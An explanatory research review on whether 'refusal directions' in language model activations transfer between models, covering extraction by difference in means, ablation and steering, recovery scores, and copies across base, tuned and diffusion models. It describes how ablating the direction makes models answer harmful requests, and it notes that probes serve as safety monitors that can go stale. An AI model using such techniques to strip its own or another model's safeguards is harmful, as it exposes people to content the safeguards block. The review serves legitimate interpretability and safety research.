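# Whether refusal directions and other safety features transfer between language models

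## What a refusal direction is and what it means for one to transfer

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which will continue almost any text it is given. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, such as requests for help with fraud or building a weapon. The part of this later training that teaches refusal is called safety tuning.

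In many safety-tuned models, researchers have found a single direction in the model's internal activity that brings about refusals. Pushing the activity along this direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing the direction makes it answer many harmful ones. Whether a finding like this also holds in a model with a different developer, architecture or safety-tuning recipe is a separate question, and people have meant several different things by it.

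### Directions, probes and steering vectors

Almost all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for every token of its input, which in the larger models is a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. This running sum is called the residual stream. Its values at a given token and layer are called activations, and together they are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis for each entry in the vector.

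A direction is a unit vector, an arrow of length one, in the space of a model's activations. Much interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) rests on the hypothesis that models represent many concepts as directions. Under this hypothesis, the further an activation lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

The standard way to find an arrow is the difference in means. Take a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, run the model on both, and record the activation $x(t)$ for each prompt $t$ at one fixed layer and token position. Then

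$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t), \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

A refusal direction is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless prompts, scaled to length one. If the residual stream had only two entries, with harmful prompts averaging (3, 1) and harmless prompts (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0) and the direction would point along the first axis. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common, such as the chat format, but keeps whatever separates them, including unintended differences in topic or vocabulary, so the direction alone is weak evidence about refusal.

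Researchers can use a direction to read a model's activations or to change its behaviour. To read them, they use a probe, a simple classifier that checks, for example, whether an activation lies beyond some threshold along the direction. To change behaviour, they can add the direction to the activations during generation, as a steering vector, or remove the activations' component along it, which is called ablation. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but researchers have to intervene and observe the behaviour to show that the model uses it. "Refusal direction" therefore refers to a difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests that also changes whether the model refuses when researchers add or remove it.

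### Thirteen models and thirteen directions

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran this test on thirteen open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. Developers gave the Qwen and Yi models their safety training through ordinary fine-tuning on examples, and the Gemma and Llama models theirs through preference optimisation, which trains a model on judgements about which of two answers is better.

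For each model, the researchers computed differences in means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, which gave a candidate vector for every layer at each of several token positions. They kept the candidate that did best on a small validation set and tested it on new prompts. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates and led to harmful answers, while adding it made the models also refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

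The paper shows those refusal rates as bar charts. The printed figures for all thirteen models come from the validation set and are based only on the first token of each response. Each model family tends to open its refusals with the same few words ("I cannot", "I'm sorry"), so the researchers used the probability that the first token begins one of these openers to approximate the probability of a refusal. The scores are log-odds, so zero means even odds, +1.6 means about 83% and −4.4 means about 1%. The researchers had already filtered the prompts so that, before any intervention, every harmful one scored above zero and every harmless one below.

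| Model | Harmful prompts, direction removed | Harmless prompts, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | −4.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | −5.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 14B | −5.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 72B | −4.2 | 1.9 |
| Yi 6B | −6.7 | 2.0 |
| Yi 34B | −11.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2B | −14.4 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 7B | −12.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | −5.3 | 5.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | −4.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | −4.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | −9.7 | 7.7 |
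| Llama-3 70B | −7.8 | 0.1 |

Every value changes sign in both columns. However, the researchers picked each direction using these same prompts and accepted only candidates that raised the harmless prompts' scores above zero, so the selection guaranteed the positive values in the right column. Llama-3 70B barely met this requirement. The sizes are also hard to compare across families because each family has its own list of openers. The results on held-out prompts are better evidence, and they show the same pattern.

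In a separate test on 159 harmful requests, the same method had a strong effect on the Qwen models, but its effect on the Llama-2 models depended heavily on the system prompt. With the direction removed, the three Qwen models in the comparison gave harmful answers to between 78% and 84% of the requests, up from 7% to 9.5% with it intact. After the same change, the three Llama-2 models gave harmful answers to 4% to 23% of the requests with their default system prompt, which tells them to behave safely, and 61% to 80% without it. The wording of that prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen models barely reacted to it when the researchers gave it to them.

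Removing the direction did little other damage. Arditi and colleagues measured an average loss of under 1% on general benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions and has questions close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Scores on it fell by 1 to 6 points in all thirteen models.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" finds a separate direction in each of thirteen models, rather than one vector that they all share. It computes each direction from that model's own activations, and the best layer ranges from about a quarter to more than three quarters of the way through the network. The paper does not take a vector from one model and test it in another. It shows that the same method works in many models, which is a good reason to ask whether the directions transfer but does not establish that they do. The paper uses "refusal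 direction" as a functional label, since the underlying concept might be harm, danger, or something with no simple name.

### Four claims that go by the name of transfer

The most modest claim is that repeating the method in a new model, using that model's own activations, again yields a direction that affects refusal. Success in thirteen out of thirteen models strongly supports this claim for chat models from 2023 and 2024. The method has worked less well on later models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested it on four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Ablating the direction raised harmful compliance in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by a relative 5% to 30%.

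A much stronger claim is that the same vector works unchanged when it is copied from the source model, where it was found, and added to the activations of a target model. Often this is impossible because the models' activations differ in size, and a list of 2,048 numbers can't be added to a list of 4,096. Even when the sizes match, the vector may not work, because training doesn't fix what each axis of the residual stream represents. Two networks could carry out identical computations with their axes rotated relative to each other, so a direction that represents "harmful" in one would mean little in the other. Copying might work where the two models share a coordinate system, most plausibly because they descend from the same base model.

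An intermediate claim is that the vector works after translation. A researcher runs both models on the same prompts, fits a map, usually linear, that predicts the target model's activations from the source model's, and applies the map to the direction. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) did this for refusal in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, and the result depended on the prompts used to fit the map. When these were only school mathematics problems, the translated direction reproduced 2% of the effect of the target's own direction. The figure was 54% with ordinary questions from nine fields, and 102% with those questions plus harmful and harmless requests.

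The last claim is that a conclusion about one model also holds for another, which doesn't require moving a vector between them. For example, a study of one model might conclude that refusal is one-dimensional, or that it separates cleanly from the model's other abilities. Such a conclusion can fail in another model even when the method for finding a refusal direction works there. The method found a working direction in the reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, but the capability losses in those models showed that refusal did not separate cleanly from other abilities, although this separation had held up well in chat models. One-dimensionality is disputed even among ordinary chat models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

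*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists as unsettled whether conclusions about one family of models hold for others. It notes that nearly all research in the field has covered three families, and that most of it concerns transformers and so can't show which observations are specific to them. "Family" here means a type of architecture, such as transformers, convolutional image networks or state space models. In the literature on refusal, it usually means one developer's line of models, such as Llama or Qwen. The review connects the question to the universality hypothesis, the conjecture that different networks learn similar features and internal mechanisms. If a strong form of the hypothesis were true, conclusions would routinely transfer between families, but the review treats it as something that comparisons between families could support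 or refute.

These claims are easy to confuse. The same review credits Arditi and colleagues with discovering a "universal 'refusal direction'" in chat models. That is right if "universal" means that every model tested has one, but a reader could also take it to mean that the same direction works in every model, which they did not test. The reverse inference fails too. If a translated vector makes a target model refuse, that is good evidence that the target has something corresponding to what the source has, but it leaves open whether refusal in the target is one-dimensional. The result would be the same if the target had five directions that each trigger a refusal and the translated vector matched one of them.

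### Why anyone would want to reuse a direction

Developers have begun to use probes as working safety tools. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes went from a diagnostic technique to a way of actively monitoring for high-stakes or deceptive interactions. Much of their appeal is that they need little extra computation, because they reuse activations the model has already computed. The alternative is to run a second language model over the full output.

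Developers fine-tune, compress and eventually replace models, and a probe fitted to the old activations may misread the new ones without any outward sign. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested this and found that quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, left most monitors intact, while lightweight fine-tuning often made them stale. In many of the stale cases, the signal was still present in the activations but no longer aligned with the probe, and realignment without new labels sometimes repaired the monitor. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) sets up a similar comparison by scoring the same prompts with the same probe in the original and changed models. It also compares models that differ only in quantization, to check that any shift comes from a learned update and not from compression.

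Transfer is easier to an updated model, which still shares most of its weights with the old one, than to a successor trained from scratch. For that successor, the developer can either carry the old tool across or build a new one. Carrying it across saves little work in the case of refusal because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, anybody who has the target's activations and a few dozen harmful and harmless prompts can compute a native direction (one found in the target itself). People who want to misuse the direction can do the same. Refusal is worth studying across models mainly because it makes a good test. The native direction is easy to compute and its effect is easy to see, so researchers can always compare the transferred direction with it. Transfer is more useful in practice for concepts with few labelled examples.

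### Measuring how much of a direction carries over

Holding the carried direction against the native one is what the usual measure does. Armstrong and colleagues call it recovery:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

Here $E_0$ is the behaviour with no intervention, and the other two terms are the behaviour under the carried and the native direction at the same strength. In an invented example, a target model refuses 2% of harmless prompts with no intervention, 52% when an experimenter adds its native direction, and 29% with a direction carried over from another model. The native direction adds 50 points of refusal and the carried one adds 27, so recovery is 27/50, or 54%. For ablation, recovery compares drops in refusal on harmful prompts. If the native direction brings refusal down from 90% to 10% and the carried one brings it down to 30%, recovery is 60/80,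 or 75%.

A score of zero means that the carried direction had no effect, and 100% means that it had as much effect as the native one. A carried direction can score below zero if it pushes behaviour the wrong way. It can also score above 100%, because the native direction is only the best that a particular method found.

The ratio is sensitive to small changes when its denominator, the native direction's effect, is small. Armstrong and colleagues scored refusal on 64 held-out harmless prompts, so one changed answer shifts the refusal rate by about 1.6 points. That changes recovery by about 3 points if the native direction accounts for 50 points of refusal, and by about 16 if it accounts for 10. They therefore used a model as a target only if it already refused at least half of the harmful prompts and its own direction raised refusal of harmless ones by at least 30 points. Ten of their eleven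 models qualified. Small denominators still affected the results. When they added only 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the data used to fit the map, six of the eight weakest runs had Llama-3.2-1B as the target, and its native effect is among the smallest. The rule is sensible, but it means that average recovery describes only models in which the native direction already works.

Recovery also depends on the strength at which the directions are applied. The researchers compared directions at the lowest strength they tested at which the native direction made the target refuse half of the harmless prompts. The carried directions that recovered 54% at that strength recovered 67% across the whole range of strengths, in a check the researchers ran once. A single recovery figure can therefore distinguish "about half" from "nearly all", but not much finer differences.

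A high recovery would mean little if adding any sufficiently large vector produced refusals. Experimenters check for this with three controls, all of the same magnitude as the direction being tested. The first is a random direction in the target's space, which shows the effect of adding a vector of that size. The second, an orthogonal control, is a random direction with any component along the native direction removed, so that accidental overlap cannot contribute to the effect. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is already nearly orthogonal to any given direction, so these two controls usually agree. The third is a random direction from the source model, sent through the same map and added to the target. It would reveal whether the map tended to turn every direction towards refusal. In the experiments of Armstrong and colleagues, none of the controls recovered more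 than 1% of the native effect when added. They also cite an experiment by Syed (2026) with a direction for misaligned behaviour, in which the mapped direction changed the target's behaviour but the random and orthogonal controls changed it about as much. Without those controls, the result would have looked like a successful transfer.

Researchers commonly count refusals by searching each answer for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues used a list of twelve, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of them. In one of their examples, a model's answer to a request for proof that the Earth is flat explained that there is none, but it counted as compliance because it contained no listed phrase. Another model's answer opened with a stock apology and then gave harmful advice, but it counted as a refusal. Because of such errors, they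 also used a second model, Llama Guard 2, to classify whether each answer contained harmful content.

Phrase matching makes more errors on some models than on others. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked a list of 31 phrases against human labels on 200 answers from 32 models. The list classified 77.5% of the answers correctly. When it flagged a refusal, it was nearly always correct, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals that the annotators found, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language.

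An error rate like that distorts recovery less than it distorts the raw refusal rates. Suppose the list catches a fixed share of true refusals, say 56%, and has no false positives. The three rates in the invented case shrink from 2%, 52% and 29% to about 1%, 29% and 16%, but recovery is still 54% because the share cancels from the numerator and denominator. Recovery becomes unreliable if the target phrases its refusals differently under the carried direction than under the native one. In the sample answers that Armstrong and colleagues print, Llama-3.1-70B declines in almost the same words under both, which is some reassurance, though there are only two examples. The error doesn't cancel in comparisons of raw refusal rates between model families that phrase their refusals differently. That study dropped Mistral-7B as a target because the phrase count put its refusals of harmful prompts at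 9%, but a phrase count can't distinguish a model that seldom refuses from one that refuses in words missing from the list.

Ablation needs a stricter check than counting stock refusal phrases, because an answer without one may be harmful, evasive or gibberish. Ablating Gemma-2-27B's own direction made every response repetitive, yet Llama Guard 3, a later version of the same judge, flagged 91% of them as unsafe. Armstrong and colleagues left Gemma-2-27B out of their ablation averages, under a rule they added after the main run, and report that including it changes no conclusion. For the remaining targets, Llama Guard 3's results broadly agree with the phrase counts. The judge flagged 33% to 54% of answers as unsafe after ablation of a transferred direction, depending on the map, compared with 53% for the native direction and 6% to 8% for untouched models and random controls.

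*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a judge of this kind, Llama Guard 3, against human raters, and it matched their consensus on 94.8% of 97 answers. Its mistakes were not evenly distributed, however. For RWKV, a language model that uses a recurrent design instead of attention, the judge had scored 32.3% of the answers under a random control as harmful. The human raters found far fewer harmful answers, so the judge's errors had made the real direction's effect look more like the control's than it was.

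## Copying a direction unchanged from one model to another

The simplest way to attempt transfer is to copy the source model's direction and add or ablate it in the target model without adjusting the direction. Whether this can work depends first on whether the two models share coordinates.

### Why the two models need the same coordinates

Each layer of a transformer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix of weights to read from it, and uses another matrix to write its result back. Suppose someone rotates every activation $x$ by a rotation matrix $Q$, so that the stream now holds $Qx$. To compensate, they replace each reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}$ and each writing matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$. A layer that reads the rotated stream then gets

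$$(W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top})(Qx) = W_{\text{in}}x,$$

which is what it got before, because $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity matrix. The rotated model produces the same text as the original, but a concept that used to lie along $r$ now lies along $Qr$.

A two-dimensional example shows how a copied direction can fail. In the source model, harmful prompts average (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), so refusal lies along (1, 0). The target model is the same network with its activation space rotated a quarter turn counterclockwise. Its harmful prompts average (−1, 3) and its harmless ones (−1, 1), so refusal lies along (0, 1). These two directions are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding 2 units of the source's direction to a harmless activation in the target moves it from (−1, 1) to (1, 1) but leaves its refusal coordinate at 1. Ablating the source's direction changes a harmful activation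 from (−1, 3) to (0, 3) but leaves its refusal coordinate at 3. Neither intervention affects refusal, even though both models represent the same concept and use it in the same way.

In most real cases, the cosine $c$ between the copied direction and the native one is between 0 and 1. Adding one unit of the copied direction then moves the activation $c$ units along the native direction. If an activation lies along the native direction, ablating the copied one removes only a fraction $c^2$ of that component. At a cosine of 0.5, addition moves the activation half as far as the native direction would, and ablation removes a quarter of the component. An experimenter can compensate for the weaker addition by adding more of the vector, but ablation has no adjustable strength.

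A vector copied between separately trained models should do no better than a random one. In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, its cosine with the target model's own direction would typically have a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016.

Fine-tuning is different because it starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only a little. Rotating the network's internal coordinates would not improve its performance, so further training does not push the weights toward a rotation. A base model and its descendants therefore probably share coordinates, but only an experiment can show to what extent.

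### Truth carries over from a base model, and refusal mostly doesn't

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. Their main case compares three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's finished Instruct model, and a model that a different team made from the same base by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. The Instruct and SFT models were therefore trained separately from the same base.

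The researchers began with a concept that a base model should already have, the difference between true and false statements. For each of the three models, they computed a direction as the difference in means between true and false sentences about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols. The three directions had high cosine similarity. A probe built from the base model's direction also worked on the Instruct model's activations. Across six sets of statements, its accuracy was between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than that of a probe built from the Instruct model's own direction.

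Steering gave the same result. The researchers asked each model to label statements TRUE or FALSE and used the truth direction to flip its answer. In the Instruct model, the base model's direction was 96% to 106% as effective as the model's own, depending on the set of statements. The range was 100% to 103% for a second pair, the base and Instruct versions of Mistral-7B.

Whole activations could also be copied from a base model to its tuned version. Du and colleagues recorded the base model's activation at a given layer and token while it processed a true statement, then substituted it into the tuned model while that model processed a false one. The tuned model's answer almost always shifted towards TRUE, much as it did when the activation came from the tuned model itself. Copying from the tuned model to the base model often failed. The researchers conclude that tuning keeps the old representations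 of facts and adds new ones. The base-to-tuned result matters most for the question of coordinates, because it would be very hard to explain if tuning had rotated the residual stream.

The results for refusal were different. The researchers computed each model's refusal direction using Arditi and colleagues' method. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of both tuned models. They then tested the directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, counting an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase. They repeated the test on a small Qwen model and a Gemma model. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each tuned model refused, and the last column gives recovery scores calculated from those percentages with the recovery formula.

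| Tuned model and test | No intervention | Own direction | Base model's direction | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmful prompts, direction ablated* | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | 99 | 79 | 99 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 3% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat | 85 | 4 | 13 | 89% |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 98 | 0 | 87 | 11% |
| *Harmless prompts, direction added* | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | 1 | 100 | 85 | 85% |
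| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 0 | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat | 3 | 68 | 27 | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 2 | 75 | 9 | 10% |

Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers to tuned models only to a limited extent. This fits Gemma and the Llama Instruct model but is too strong for Qwen, where ablating the base model's direction removed nearly as many refusals as ablating the tuned model's own. The SFT model's result is also puzzling, because the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless prompts, compared with 59% in the base model itself. The researchers suggest that the SFT model may simply be quick to refuse. The refusal tables don't include results for random vectors of the same size, so we can't tell whether any vector that large would have had the same effect.

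The most informative copy in the experiment was between the SFT and Instruct models, which different teams had tuned from the same base model on different data. Adding the SFT model's refusal direction to the Instruct model made it refuse 98% of harmless prompts, compared with 100% for its own direction. Ablating the same vector reduced its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 36%, a recovery of 64%. Copying the base model's direction worked far less well. The cause must be that direction itself rather than a difference in coordinates, because the two tuned models could share coordinates only by inheriting them from the base model.

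The base model's own results suggest that its direction is a poor candidate for controlling refusals in another model, because it barely affects refusals of harmful prompts in the base model itself. The base model refused only 21% of harmful prompts to begin with, and ablating the direction lowered that to 17%, although adding the direction did have an effect.

Some of the gap may also come from how the researchers set up the comparison. They used official chat formats for the tuned models and wrote separate formats for the base models. For Llama, they also took the three directions from different token positions, though always from layer 11. A difference in means depends on the text around the request and the token at which it is measured, so part of the low cosine similarity could be unrelated to tuning. The truth experiment, as the paper describes it, used one plain-text format throughout.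 Qwen's base format was nearly identical to its chat format, and ablation transferred best in Qwen. But Gemma's directions also came from matching layers and positions, and copying still failed, so the set-up is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The lengths of the vectors also complicate the results. In the addition test, the researchers added each vector at the length it had in its source model, whereas ablation uses only the vector's direction. If a base model's averages for harmful and harmless prompts are close together, its vector will be short, and adding it will have a weak effect even if its direction is right. A vector with the right direction but too little length would produce Qwen's pattern of 89% recovery under ablation and 37% under addition. Rescaling the vectors to equal length would test this explanation.

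### Whether base models already have the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues report in an appendix that base models already express the chat model's refusal direction, which seems to suggest the opposite. According to Du and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues (2024) found in the post *Base LLMs Refuse Too* that base models refuse some harmful requests and that a refusal direction copied from an instruct model works in its base model. Du and colleagues accept this backward transfer, although their own tables contain only forward copies.

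These findings are compatible because they concern different vectors. Arditi et al. and Kissane et al. started with the tuned model's direction and looked for it in the base model. Du et al. computed a new direction from the base model's activations and tried it in the tuned model. A base model can contain the tuned model's direction even if its own difference in means points elsewhere.

Suppose that a base model and a tuned model share two axes, the first tracking criminal or violent subject matter and the second leading to refusal. In the base model, the average harmful prompt differs from the average harmless one by (10, 1), because the subject matter has a strong effect on the model's activations but the model seldom refuses. In the tuned model, the difference is (1, 10). The cosine between these two vectors is about 0.2, so they look like different directions. Yet the base model's harmful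 prompts still lie, on average, about 2 units further along the tuned model's direction than its harmless ones do, which is about a fifth of the 10-unit difference in the tuned model.

The same example explains how a refusal vector can transfer from the tuned model to the base model but not the other way. Scaled to length one, the tuned model's vector has a component of 0.995 along the refusal axis, and the base model's has 0.1. The tuned vector therefore triggers refusal in either model, while the base vector mostly pushes activations along the subject-matter axis. Cosine similarity can't reveal this asymmetry because it doesn't depend on which vector is the source.

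This account fits the published results, but nobody has confirmed it by measuring the two components separately. It implies that safety tuning strengthens something the base model already had and connects it more firmly to refusal. A direction to be copied should therefore come from a model in which the behaviour is well developed. The models must also share coordinates, but that can't make up for a source vector that represents the behaviour poorly.

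### Vectors for mathematics and for favourite animals

Refusal is an awkward test of whether models share coordinates because much of it comes from safety tuning. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) studied how models solve mathematics problems, which base models can already do to some degree. They kept a model's weights fixed and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector for each layer, rewarding correct answers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, these vectors, which were learned rather than computed as differences in means, raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 14% to 43%, almost as much as retraining the whole model did.

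The researchers then copied each model's vectors, unchanged, into other models of the same family, width and depth. They scored each copy with essentially the same measure as recovery, but used accuracy instead of refusals.

| Vectors copied | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruct | 94% | 55% | 74% |
| Instruct to base | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| Base to mathematics version | 36% | 32% | – |
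| Mathematics version to base | 32% | 74% | – |
| Instruct to mathematics version | 21% | 5% | – |
| Mathematics version to instruct | 31% | −34% | – |

Thirteen of the fourteen copies helped, though the typical copy recovered only about a third of the native gain. Sinii and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning and instruction tuning largely preserve the directions behind better mathematics. "Largely" is too strong, since recovery ranged from 94% to −34%. The table does support the weaker claim that related models share enough of their coordinates for a raw copy to help in most cases.

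Copies to or from a base model averaged 50%, while the four between an instruct and a mathematics version averaged 6%. Two specialised versions may differ more from each other than either does from the base. In all three families, copying from base to instruct worked better than the reverse, which is the opposite of the pattern for refusal. A plausible reason is that the instruct model keeps the mathematical ability that the base model's vectors draw on, whereas vectors trained in the instruct model can also rely on things that only instruction tuning added.

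Copied vectors may work partly by making a good opening word more likely. When the researchers trained a vector at the last layer alone, it mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with a particular word, "To" in the Qwen model and "Step" in the Llama model. Putting "To" at the start of the Qwen model's answers produced about three quarters of that vector's gain. Transferring this effect would still require the two models to share coordinates at the output, but it would be little evidence that they reason in the same way.

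Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer less direct evidence in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of cats, generates sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers acquires the trait, even though the numbers have nothing to do with cats. The researchers argue that the trait acts like a steering vector that affects how the teacher talks about animals and also slightly changes which numbers it picks, so a student that learns to reproduce those slight changes also learns the vector.

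If this is right, the side effects should depend on the details of each model, and models with shared coordinates should have similar side effects. The researchers tested this with ten traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which come from different developers. They steered each model with its own vector for a trait, without copying any vectors between the models. They then measured whether steering made the model better at predicting text that the other model had written under the influence of the same trait. Steering OLMo made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written and made no difference on ordinary text.

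Two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one an ordinary instruct model and the other trained to reason at length, gave positive results in every combination. Steering the instruct version reduced its prediction error by 61% on its own trait-laden text and by 57% on text from the reasoning version. The benefit was smaller but still present on number sequences. Since the numbers carry no meaning, a shared idea of cats or happiness would not be enough to produce this benefit. The two versions must also share some of the arbitrary detail of how a vector affects their output, probably because they have the same base model.

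Blank and colleagues also found that belonging to the same model family is not enough for a preference to transfer. They trained students of several sizes on numbers generated by a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. The student of the same size, which came from the same pretraining run, named the cat as its favourite animal 68% of the time, up from 2%. In the 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Where copying might work thus depends on whether the models descend from the same pretraining run, and model family is a poor guide to that.

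### A refusal direction from a diffusion model

Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tried copying a direction unchanged between models without that common origin. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token at a time, based only on the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model starts with a response of blanks and fills them in over several steps, and it can use the whole sequence at once. The researchers studied three such models, including LLaDA-8B-Instruct, and found a direction in each that affects refusal.

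The refusal direction worked about as well in LLaDA as such directions do in autoregressive models. Ablating it reduced refusals on 100 harmful prompts from 97% to 0%, and Llama Guard 2 rated 16% of answers safe, down from 99%. A direction computed from English prompts also lowered refusals of Chinese prompts from 97% to 1%, and one computed from Chinese prompts was nearly as effective on English prompts.

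The researchers then ablated LLaDA's direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an autoregressive model, and neither the refusal rate nor the safety score changed measurably. They infer that the direction "does not correspond to a model-agnostic refusal or safety axis" and that it reflects representations specific to diffusion models.

The lack of measurable change when a refusal direction is copied between LLaDA and Llama-3 doesn't show whether the two models share a concept of refusal. They were trained separately, so their axes have no reason to match even if both represent refusal in exactly the same way. A copied direction would then have a cosine of around 0.016 with the right one, and ablating it would remove about $0.016^2$, or one part in 4,000, of the refusal component, which is too little for any refusal count to detect. One would expect the same result if the models had nothing in common.

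Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in thirteen models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. LLaDA's vector failed when copied into Llama, which shows that it does not represent Llama's refusal direction in Llama's coordinates. The two directions could still play the same role in their respective models.

The failure also doesn't show that diffusion is the cause. For that, the researchers would need to show that a raw copy succeeds between two separately trained autoregressive models of equal width, and the rotation argument predicts that it would fail there too. The success across languages isn't a fair comparison, because the English and Chinese prompts ran through the same weights and therefore the same coordinates. The two tests differ in much more than whether a language or an architecture changed.

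LLaDA and its variant LLaDA-1.5, both included in the study by Shnaidman and colleagues, would have been a better pair. Their effective directions came from much the same layers and token positions. Copying a direction unchanged between them would have tested whether its coordinates still work after further tuning of a diffusion model. For LLaDA and Llama-3, translating the direction through a fitted map before trying it in Llama could show whether Llama lacks the concept or represents it along different axes.

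## How training recipe and architecture change refusal inside the model

A fitted map can correct for a difference in axes, but it can't transfer a direction if the target model has nothing that corresponds to it. Two models may refuse the same requests through different internal processes. One might compute the decision to refuse at the end of the prompt and the other midway through its reasoning, or one might rely on a few components and the other on many. Differences in training recipe or architecture could change how refusal works.

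### The main recipes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches refusal through example answers, and preference optimisation teaches it through judgements about which of two answers is better. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) compares several versions of preference optimisation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) scores the model's preference relative to a fixed reference model's, while odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference term to the SFT objective.

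In adversarial training on activations, an algorithm looks for small changes to the activations that would make the model comply with a harmful request, and the model learns to refuse despite them. Deliberative alignment, a newer recipe, teaches a model to reason about a safety policy before it answers. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, the model first imitates examples that recall the policy and reason from it, then goes through reinforcement learning with rewards from a judge model. OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B this way.

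### Three recipes on three base models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B separately with SFT, ORPO and reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT), in which each example answer begins with reasoning about whether the request is safe or harmful. For SFT and Ra-SFT, they used the same 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety-related ones. ORPO needs a rejected answer as well as a preferred one for every prompt, so they built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it. ORPO therefore differed from the other two recipes in its data as well as its training objective, although the researchers describe the objective as the only thing that varied.

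The paper computes each tuned model's refusal direction at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The three tuned versions of each base model (SFT, ORPO and Ra-SFT) should share its coordinates, so the cosine similarity between their directions is meaningful. In all three base models, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the Ra-SFT direction, and all three had moved away from the base model's. The paper graphs most of these similarities and gives figures only for SFT and ORPO in Gemma, where the cosine similarity was about 0.8 in the middle layers and fell slowly to 0.72 in the late ones.

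Nguyen and colleagues recomputed each direction on resampled prompts to see how much it varied by chance. The new directions had a cosine above 0.9 with the originals, except in the early and middle layers of the tuned Qwen models, where it was 0.7 to 0.8. A cosine of 0.72 in Gemma therefore reflects a real but moderate difference. Adding such a direction should move activations nearly three quarters as far along the native direction as adding the native one would, and ablating it should remove about half of the native component. The researchers did not test this by copying directions between their models.

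The recipes also differed in where the direction was strongest. Under SFT and ORPO, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, relative to activation size, peaked in layers 22–27 of Llama and 22–30 of Qwen and then shrank. Under Ra-SFT, it grew gradually through both networks without a sharp peak. Gemma fits this pattern less well because its ORPO direction was largest in the late layers. The usual extraction method takes the direction from one layer, which is easier to justify when the model has a clear peak.

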